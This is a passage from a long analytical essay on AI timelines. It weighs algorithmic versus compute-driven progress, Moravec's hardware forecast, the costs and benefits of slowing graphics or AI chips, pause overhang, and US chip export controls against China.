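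Yet progress did not stall when those gains were used up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the least computation needed to reach a given capability fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. This measures catch-up progress, which is easier than progress at the frontier because followers can learn from existing models, and it includes improvements made after the main stage of training. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field has relied on a single lucky discovery since 2017. Each discovery can be made only once, but new ones have followed so far, and what sustains them remains an open question.

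### If computing power grows more slowly

One answer is more experiments on more chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a forecast on it. Write Y for the time horizon, C for training computation, E for computation spent on experiments and A for algorithmic efficiency. Their two assumptions are

Y = F(AC) and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ.

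The first makes the horizon depend on effective compute. The second makes algorithmic progress depend on experiments, with a positive β meaning that new ideas get harder to find. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate can be steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. Writing g for growth rates, this means

g_A = (λ/β) g_E.

Algorithms therefore improve in proportion to the growth of experimental computing. If computing for training and computing for experiments grow at the same rate and F is a power law, the growth rate of the time horizon is also proportional to that of computing. Halving the growth rate of computing would then halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

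Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation left after accounting for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95% after an adjustment for how well the developers had divided computation between network size and training text. The relationship levels off somewhat at the top, and they don't consider two families decisive evidence.

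Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI that can do a month-long task with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

A one-time hardware gain could change this forecast more than the others. Whitfill and colleagues assume that FLOP per dollar will keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and those years include much of the move to low-precision arithmetic. If spending grows by 30% a year after 2028 and hardware improves 1.7-fold a year, computing power grows 2.2-fold a year. With hardware improving only 1.32-fold a year, computing power grows 1.7-fold, and the time horizon grows about a third more slowly.

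Anthropic's account of its own models seems to support the opposite view. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Three successive Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, because reinforcement learning (training on tasks with rewards) improved the later ones.

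The word "most" allows for exceptions. A commenter in the thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more.

Kaplan's statement conflicts less with the slowdown model than it appears to. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and in Whitfill's model algorithms can supply most of the gains while computing power limits how fast people find them. What matters is how far researchers, human or artificial, can stand in for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt:

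software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Suppose algorithms supply two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, labour and computing have been growing equally fast, and the growth rate of computing then halves while that of labour stays the same. Total growth falls by half if algorithmic progress depends only on computing for experiments, by about a third with Greenblatt's exponents, and by a sixth if it depends only on labour. Kaplan's statement therefore weakens the case for a long delay only if the algorithms came mainly from labour.

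### How wide a forecast should be

Hardly anyone in 2005 expected gaming cards to matter to AI, so a forecaster might reasonably allow for another surprise of that size, in either direction. The faster effective compute is already growing, the less such a surprise shifts the forecast date. A tenfold surprise shifts it by one year if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and by 3.3 years if effective compute doubles each year.

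How much past accidents should change a forecast also depends on how uncertain it already was, and they matter mostly for narrow forecasts. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If someone is unsure of the required computation by a factor of 100, or two powers of ten, adding an independent tenfold uncertainty raises the total to √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.2 powers of ten, an increase of 12%. Cotra's forecast would barely have changed. For someone unsure by only half a power of ten, the same addition would raise the total to 1.1 powers of ten, more than double.

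Recent revisions to AI forecasts support wide forecast ranges better than the history of the GPU does, because they show the same people changing their forecasts of the same things. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated programmer moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months before April 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) went from "at least the better part of a decade" to superintelligence by 2030, also within three months.

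Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%.

### Moravec's 1998 forecast

If GPUs were a fluke, forecasts from before GPU computing may have come true for the wrong reason and deserve less credit. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) is the best test case. Moravec argued that AI improves as fast as the hardware available to researchers, and he estimated the hardware needed from the eye. The retina seems to make ten million detections of edges and movement a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching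 it takes about 10^14. Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in the 2020s.

Krizhevsky's two GTX 580 cards, a 2010 model, together cost about $1,000 and had a theoretical speed of about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.46 years, $1,000 of graphics cards would reach 10^14 FLOP/s in about 2023. If programs achieve only 30% of the theoretical speed, the date is about 2027. Both dates fall in the decade Moravec named, though the comparison is rough because he counted instructions, not FLOP.

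Moravec based his forecast of computing power on general-purpose computers, whose speed seemed to be doubling every year in the late 1990s, but the power did not arrive by that route. When a commenter suggested that specialised hardware could get there sooner, Moravec agreed that graphics hardware was a strong example but added that "the advantage may be fleeting" (in his replies to critics in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, published with Hanson, 1998).

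Without graphics cards, the 1998 forecast would have missed its date, because CPUs improved too slowly. In 2009, $1,000 spent on Intel's Core i7-960 bought about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP/s, a little over nine doublings short of 10^14. At the CPU rates considered earlier, $1,000 would buy 10^14 FLOP/s in about 2031 with a doubling every 2.3 years, in 2034 with one every 2.7 years, and not until the 2050s at the slow Geekbench rate. At the two faster rates, the forecast would have been off by only a few years, which is fairly accurate for one made in 1998.

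Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power deserves less credit. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls putting it at 10^12 operations a second in 1974, 10^13 in the mid-1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build the required machine in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. His later forecasts stayed at around 2020 to 2030 even as his estimate rose, because computing got cheaper faster than he had expected. When computing power grows exponentially at a steady rate, a 100-fold error in the estimate shifts the forecast by fewer than seven doubling times.

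Moravec's forecast of AI has a mixed record. Computers that can do a lot of human intellectual work did appear in the 2020s, and he correctly expected developers to train them on big machines and then copy the result. But he guessed that those machines might be 1,000 times as powerful as an ordinary computer, and a machine that size would need about 32 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. He also expected a robotics industry to lead the way, and robots are still behind chatbots.

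In 1998, Robin Hanson objected that if the computer on each researcher's desk sets the pace of AI progress, funders should sack most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model in which 1,000 researchers reach human-level AI in year 20. Sacking half of them and doubling the others' computing power brings that forward to year 19, and keeping only ten brings it forward to year 14, provided the ten can make all the discoveries. He doubted that they could, because many contributions depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model still needed a formula relating discoveries to researchers and machines, and forecasters are arguing about that formula today.

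### A better method waiting for other hardware

Forecasts based on present trends could also underestimate progress, because a method that suits neither GPUs nor TPUs might be far better than today's. Neural networks were once poorly suited to the available hardware too. Trends fitted to GPU-friendly methods contain no information about such a method.

Suppose an overlooked method needs a new chip but would reduce the compute required by a factor of 100. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, ordinary progress would match that gain in two years. This is less time than it would take for someone to notice the method, spend two to three years designing the chip, and manufacture enough of them to compete with millions of GPUs. If growth slowed to twofold a year, ordinary progress would need more than six years to match the gain, and the method would be well worth the wait. This possibility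 should therefore have almost no influence on a forecast for 2027 and some influence on one for 2040, where it makes earlier dates more likely.

The trials of recurrent networks and hybrids make so large a saving look unlikely, except perhaps from designs very unlike the transformer.

### 2027 or 2040

Forecasts at the end of 2026 differ by more than a decade. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that 2027 will probably bring an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human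 expert before 2029. His median forecast for full automation is 2040.

Erdil attributes the gap to disagreement about the likelihood of a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips improve AI so quickly that they make years of progress in months. He puts the chance of this happening over the next three years at 10% to 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%.

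The main new evidence for the short forecast comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Three months earlier, the probability of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% even under their most aggressive model. Outsiders cannot check much of METR's assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

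Two critics' explanations raise the problem of one-time gains again. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more computing power for its researchers as AI made them more productive, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that OpenAI's rate of progress had roughly doubled once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speedups, Anthropic's new pace might continue, but there would be little reason to expect it to keep accelerating.

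Hardware history is of very little use in judging most of the assumptions behind the 2027 forecast. A year is too short for a change in the price-performance trend to matter much. At the rates in the table above, without the one-time part, a dollar buys about a quarter less computing after one year and nearly 30 times less after the 13 years to 2040. A forecaster with a date as late as Erdil's therefore has much more reason to ask which hardware gains can recur.

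Hardware history can change only one assumption in the short forecast, the one about experiments. If cheap trials on graphics cards let researchers find good methods after 2010, then cleverness can't easily replace computing power, and AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon be waiting for results. That would favour Erdil's view, but the evidence is indirect. An AI company today can run many small experiments at once, which researchers in 2009 could not, and an AI that chose its experiments better would need fewer of them.

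Measurements of algorithmic progress have a related bias. Models of an intelligence explosion often depend on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that some methods work better on bigger training runs, so part of their measured benefit comes from growth in computing power that would not occur in a software-only explosion.

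In an example with invented numbers, Davidson finds that a yearly gain of about threefold falls to 2.5-fold when training compute is held constant, and concludes that the correction is probably small. On a logarithmic scale, the reduction is about a fifth. A reduction of that size would not matter if r were 2, but it would lower an r of 1.2 to slightly below 1. Davidson asks AI companies to settle the question by publishing how well each year's new algorithms perform with the previous year's computing power.

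## Whether slowing a particular technology would have helped, or would now

Some people who expect AI to become dangerous want more time to prepare for it. If graphics cards brought deep learning forward by several years, these people might wish that someone had slowed the cards' development, and might ask governments to slow the development of AI chips now.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial value, but that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He coined the term "differential technological development" for delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, so that vaccines, for example, are ready before anyone can easily make biological weapons.

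Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, recommend looking for safety, defensive and substitute technologies to speed up. Sandberg, one of the group, gives an example of each in a chapter in *Differential Technology Development*: codes that lock a nuclear weapon make it safer, new encryption methods defend secrets against future quantum computers, and solar power does the job of fossil fuels with less harm. The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and change its timing. The group thinks both are sometimes possible, and repeats this in a later version renamed *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024).

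The value of slowing one technology is roughly

V = d × v − B,

where d is the delay to dangerous AI, in years, that remains after people have switched to substitutes, v is the worth of each year of that delay, and B is the worth of everything else people lose by getting the technology late. A three-year delay to a chip might produce a d of one year, or of zero if developers simply buy more of the older chips.

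People disagree most about v. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts what waiting costs those who are alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, might cure most of what kills them. That is about 62 million deaths a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Call this share m, and let P be the chance that superintelligence kills everybody. If survival is all that matters, another year's wait helps people now alive only if it lowers P by more than about

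m × (1 − P).

If P is 20%, a year of safety work would have to lower it by at least 0.6 percentage points to justify the delay. In Bostrom's fuller models, the best wait is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

Anyone who also counts future generations will accept a much longer wait, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever existing. Even then, waiting eventually stops being worthwhile. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) assumes that safety research has diminishing returns, so at some point an extra year lowers the risk from AI by less than it raises the risk from other inventions, such as self-replicating nanotechnology.

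### Slowing graphics chips in 1999

Suppose someone in 1999 had delayed every new graphics chip by three years. At Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.46 years, a dollar in 2012 would have bought 2.3 times less computation. Krizhevsky could have made up for that by buying five cards instead of two, for about $2,500, or by training AlexNet for just under two weeks instead of five or six days. A determined student could have done either. But CUDA would also have come out in 2010 instead of 2007, leaving programmers less time to learn it. So d is between zero and three years, and one year is a fair guess.

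The losses in B would have been certain. Gamers, film studios, engineers and scientists would all have had worse graphics for the whole period, and everyone would have waited longer for whatever benefits AI brings.

The person in 1999 would also have needed to know that graphics chips mattered. The cards of that year could not run a neural network at all, since programmable shaders were two years away. A few people, including Moravec, had noticed that graphics hardware might help AI. But hardly anyone would have put the chance that these chips would decide the timing of AI above, say, 1%. Writing p for that chance, the calculation becomes

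V = p × d × v − B.

If p is 1% and d is one year, the expected delay is less than four days, and achieving it would make every buyer of a graphics card wait three years.

Digital cameras, web search and cheap hard drives were also about as likely as graphics chips to matter for AI, and all of them did help. Somebody who slowed every technology with a 1% chance of mattering would have slowed most of the computer industry, including protective technologies.

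Early supporters of differential technological development might well have tried to speed up computing hardware, for example by subsidising Nvidia, rather than slow it down. When Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002, he listed information technology among the things to pursue vigorously, because it could make people collectively smarter and regulations easier to enforce.

Experts do no better at this even when they have a strong reason to try. Sandberg describes how the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out in the 1960s how to make surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no harm in letting him publish, and American engineers used his book to design stealth bombers. Sandberg expects differential development to work worst for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are indirect and mixed, and programmable graphics chips are a general-purpose technology.

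Waiting for better evidence about a technology can make it harder to change, a problem policy researchers call the Collingridge dilemma. The think tank Demos Helsinki explains that few people know what a new technology will do while it is still easy to change, and that by the time they know, it has become entrenched. For graphics chips, good evidence came with AlexNet in 2012, when Nvidia had already been selling CUDA cards for five years.

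### Would a later start have been safer?

Even with perfect hindsight, slowing the technology might have done more harm than good. Some people argue that an early start on weak hardware is the safest way to develop AI, because researchers get more years to study neural networks while the networks are too small to do much damage. If deep learning starts late, they argue, more computing power is already available, and developers can quickly move through network sizes that would otherwise have taken years to reach.

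Some invented dates show how this could happen. Suppose that in our history, deep learning takes off in 2012 and AI matches the best human researchers in 2030. Without graphics cards, deep learning takes off in 2018, but bigger budgets and better CPUs let developers make up half the lost time, so AI reaches the same milestone in 2033. The world gains three calendar years but has only 15 years of experience with deep learning by then, instead of 18. If an extra year is worth a for things that don't depend on having neural networks to study, such as treaties and general theory, and a year spent studying real networks is worth b, then the change is worth 3a − 3b, and the delay does harm whenever b is larger than a.

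*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a mathematical model of how fast to expand a risky technology, assumes that problems are at least as easy to fix while the technology is small as when it is large. In the model, a harmful technology becomes safe at a rate λ(l, t), where l is the scale of use and t is time, and λ never rises as l grows. This favours the early start, because it makes time spent at small scale especially useful. The assumption seems right for institutions, which need time to write rules before an industry gets big. It is less clearly right for technical research, since some faults of large language models don't show up in small ones. Few people worked on the safety of neural networks in the years just after 2012, so losing those years might not have mattered much.

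The opposite argument is that slowing chip progress delays everything and leaves less computing power unused. If nobody can buy a faster chip, a new method cannot suddenly run on hardware a hundred times better than its inventors needed. Both arguments can be right, because they concern different policies. Holding back methods while chips improve creates a hardware overhang, which holding back chips would shrink.

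Graphics cards fit neither case neatly. Slowing them would have held back research by pricing students out, while CPUs and supercomputers went on improving. A world without the cards could therefore have had more unused computing power than ours did, in supercomputers and Google's data centres. This makes graphics chips a poor technology to slow for somebody in 1999 who wanted AI to develop gradually.

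Overhang is also a common objection to pausing AI today. Its size depends on what continues during the pause. In the forecasting example, computing power per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, spending grows 2.5-fold and methods improve threefold, for about tenfold growth in all. If governments forbid larger training runs for five years and only the chips improve, developers come out of the pause with 3.7 times as much computing power for their money, equivalent to about seven months of normal progress. If their budgets keep growing too, they have about 360 times as much, equivalent to 2.6 years. If researchers also keep improving methods through small experiments, developers could in principle make almost all five years of progress at once when the pause ends.

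A long ban on larger training runs would probably create less overhang, or computing power ready to use when the ban ended, than the history of AlexNet suggests. In 2012, deep learning researchers could use chips whose development gamers had paid for. AI customers now pay for most of the progress in chips themselves, so a long ban would cut the orders that fund new ones. Some overhang would still build up, because companies would want chips to run the models they already had.

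### Stopping chips, research or spending

The same growth rates can be used to compare policies. If one input stops growing for three years and the others carry on, a distant milestone slips by

d = 3 × log(g) / log(G),

where g is the yearly growth factor of that input and G is the growth factor of everything together.

| What stops growing for three years | Yearly growth | Delay | What could undo the delay afterwards |
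|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 4 months | Designs that chip companies finished but could not sell |
| Spending | 2.5 | 14 months | Investors who are ready to spend much more at once |
| Methods | 3 | 17 months | Trials on computers 34 times more powerful |

Stopping the chip factories would affect the first two rows together, because money cannot buy chips that nobody makes. The resulting delay would be about a year and a half. It would approach the full three years if better methods depend mainly on experiments that need more chips, as they do in the model by Whitfill and colleagues.

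A limit on spending is the easiest to undo. Regulators can read company accounts, but as soon as they lift the limit, a developer can order as much hardware as factories can supply. Ideas are harder to police because they spread through papers and conversation. But Sandberg points out that research is more sensitive to bans than the finished technology, since most researchers work openly in institutions that obey the law and need funding.

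### Three proposals

Gwern made an early case for slowing chips in *Slowing Moore's Law*. The aim was to make AI built from scratch more likely to arrive before brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Emulation would need enormous computing power, while Gwern thought that AI built from scratch might depend more on new ideas, so regulating chip factories would delay emulation. But the leading kind of AI built from scratch also turned out to need enormous computing power, so the same policy would now delay the technology that Gwern expected it to favour.

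Chip production had never met serious opposition from governments, so Gwern looked for evidence in accidents. In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit an area that made about a quarter of the world's hard drives. Gwern estimated that by the following March, prices were two years behind their old trend. The backup company Backblaze did not match its September 2011 cost per gigabyte until September 2013. Gwern had expected prices to resume falling at their former rate, so that a dollar would buy about 79 gigabytes by August 2014, but it bought only 33. This suggests a temporary shock can have lasting effects. But the manufacturers had also merged until only three were left, and people were buying tablets instead of PCs, so the floods were probably not the whole cause.

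Gwern worries more about the harm from slowing chip development than about whether it would work. Cheaper processors benefit poor countries and almost every industry, and slower economic growth kills people. Gwern writes that the case for slowing chips would have to be very solid, and does not claim to make that case.

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) considers the wider question of slowing AI by any peaceful means. Grace thought that people worried about AI had dismissed the idea too quickly, as if it required either terrorism or a world government. The options she lists are mostly mundane: funders could move money to safer projects, laboratories could publish less or agree on precautions, and governments could limit the computing power available. Such restraint is not unusual. Almost nobody tries to clone people, and US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines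 for about three decades. The vaccine example also shows that caution can do serious harm, since strep A killed some 500,000 people a year during that time.

Her critics' strongest worry is that the careful will slow down and the careless will win. Grace answers with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build powerful AI, at a cost of 1. Someone who builds alone takes 10 from the other. But if anybody builds, there is a chance p that everything is destroyed and both players lose 10. The expected result of building is

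- 9 − 20p if the other player holds back, compared with 0 for also holding back;
- −1 − 10p if the other player builds, compared with −10 for holding back.

Whatever the other player does, building is better when p is below 45% and worse when p is above 90%. Between those values, each player does best by copying the other, so they could both stop if each trusted the other to stop. Grace works through the case where p is 50%.

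The numbers are invented, as Grace says, and human extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of a research project. With a larger loss, players would hold back at much lower values of p. But players act on their own estimate of p. Grace reports that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5% to 10%. At that risk, players in this version of the game would race. In her more detailed model, the better choice at a 7% risk is not to race, because half of one side's safety work also protects the other side. Whether racing makes sense therefore depends on details that neither side in the argument knows well.

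The short post *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?* asks what would happen if production fell by 95% for a few years, or if GPUs stopped getting faster, and suggests that someone could bring this about by convincing the heads of a few companies. It guesses that this might delay AI by "a few months or a year", which is a bit low for a three-year stop by the calculation above. However, a reader replied that the plan asks Nvidia to stop functioning as a business, and that any company that kept selling would gain enormously. That company might also be the one that cared least about safety. The chips already installed would keep working too. Relying on companies to volunteer is therefore a very weak plan, and a serious version would need governments.

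### From twenty chipmakers to a handful

Governments would have found it hard to slow chip development in 2000. Gwern cites a count of 20 companies that could manufacture at 130 nanometres, the generation that reached the market soon afterwards. Several firms designed competing graphics cards, which were products for playing games, and CPUs were a separate business with its own factories. A regulator would have had to restrain all these companies, in several countries.

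A few governments acting together could cut off most of the supply of AI chips, because production depends on a few companies. By the 22 and 20-nanometre generations, only five manufacturers were left, mainly because of the cost of factories. A factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and in 2017 the head of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries put the price of one for 5-nanometre chips at $14 billion to $18 billion. TSMC now makes the main AI chips of Nvidia, Google and Amazon. A single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the finest patterns, and three companies make nearly all the stacked memory.

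Sandberg's survey of past bans suggests that they tend to succeed when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decisions. Human cloning stayed rare largely because few people wanted it. The US attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s failed because anyone could copy the code. AI chips are made in some of the most conspicuous factories in the world, but almost every large company and government wants them, and no single authority controls them. Slowing chip development in 2000 would have cost little but been nearly impossible to organise, whereas today it could be organised, but at an extremely high economic cost.

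### Export controls and DeepSeek

The closest thing to a real test began in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. The controls show how people find substitutes, but they cannot show what a worldwide slowdown would do, because they were meant to hold back only one country.

Nvidia found the first loophole in the export controls by designing the H800 for Chinese customers, with the same speed as the H100 in the arithmetic used for training but slower links between chips. In Josephson's comparison, DeepSeek V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, while Meta's for Llama 3.1 took about 30.84 million on H100s, or 11 times as many. Many people took this as proof that the controls had failed, or even backfired by forcing DeepSeek to be clever.

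The comparison is weak evidence for either claim. Both figures leave out the experiments and failed runs before the final one, where a shortage of chips should hurt most. The models also differ in design. Llama uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion. Both companies trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per weight used per token, Llama needed about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 11 to 12 times DeepSeek's total of about 3.3 × 10^24. The design therefore accounts for nearly the whole difference in hours, and an hour on an H800 did about as much arithmetic as an hour on an H100.

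The controls had hardly restricted the chips that DeepSeek used for this run. Meta had deliberately chosen a simpler design, so its model is a poor measure of what American companies could do with the same hardware. DeepSeek also released its model five months later, and if methods improve threefold a year, they improve by a factor of 1.6 in that time. Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with ten times as many chips.

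Josephson expects controls to slow progress without stopping it, because companies short of chips can still find and use methods that help at any size. He adds that these methods make it harder to write rules based on computing power, because a model can become more capable while staying below the legal threshold.

The record since then is hard to interpret because the rules kept changing. The United States banned the H800 in October 2023. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed as a replacement, and that summer it reversed the decision. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a better chip than the H800, to approved Chinese buyers. Meanwhile, Chinese companies have rented computing power abroad, bought smuggled chips and turned to Huawei's chips.

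In late 2026, four years after the first US chip export controls, the best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American ones. The controls may have caused much of that gap or very little of it, because American companies were already ahead in 2022 and had more money. But if tighter chip supplies had been enough to stop Chinese progress, the gap would have grown by nearly a year every year, and it hasn't. For a policy of this kind, against a large country with good engineers, a delay of months looks more realistic than one of years.

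Export controls can also make it harder to slow chips later. Chinese chipmakers now have a government eager to fund them and customers who cannot rely on Nvidia. If they learn to make competitive chips in large numbers, the supply chain will be less concentrated, and governments that later want to slow AI everywhere will also need China's agreement.
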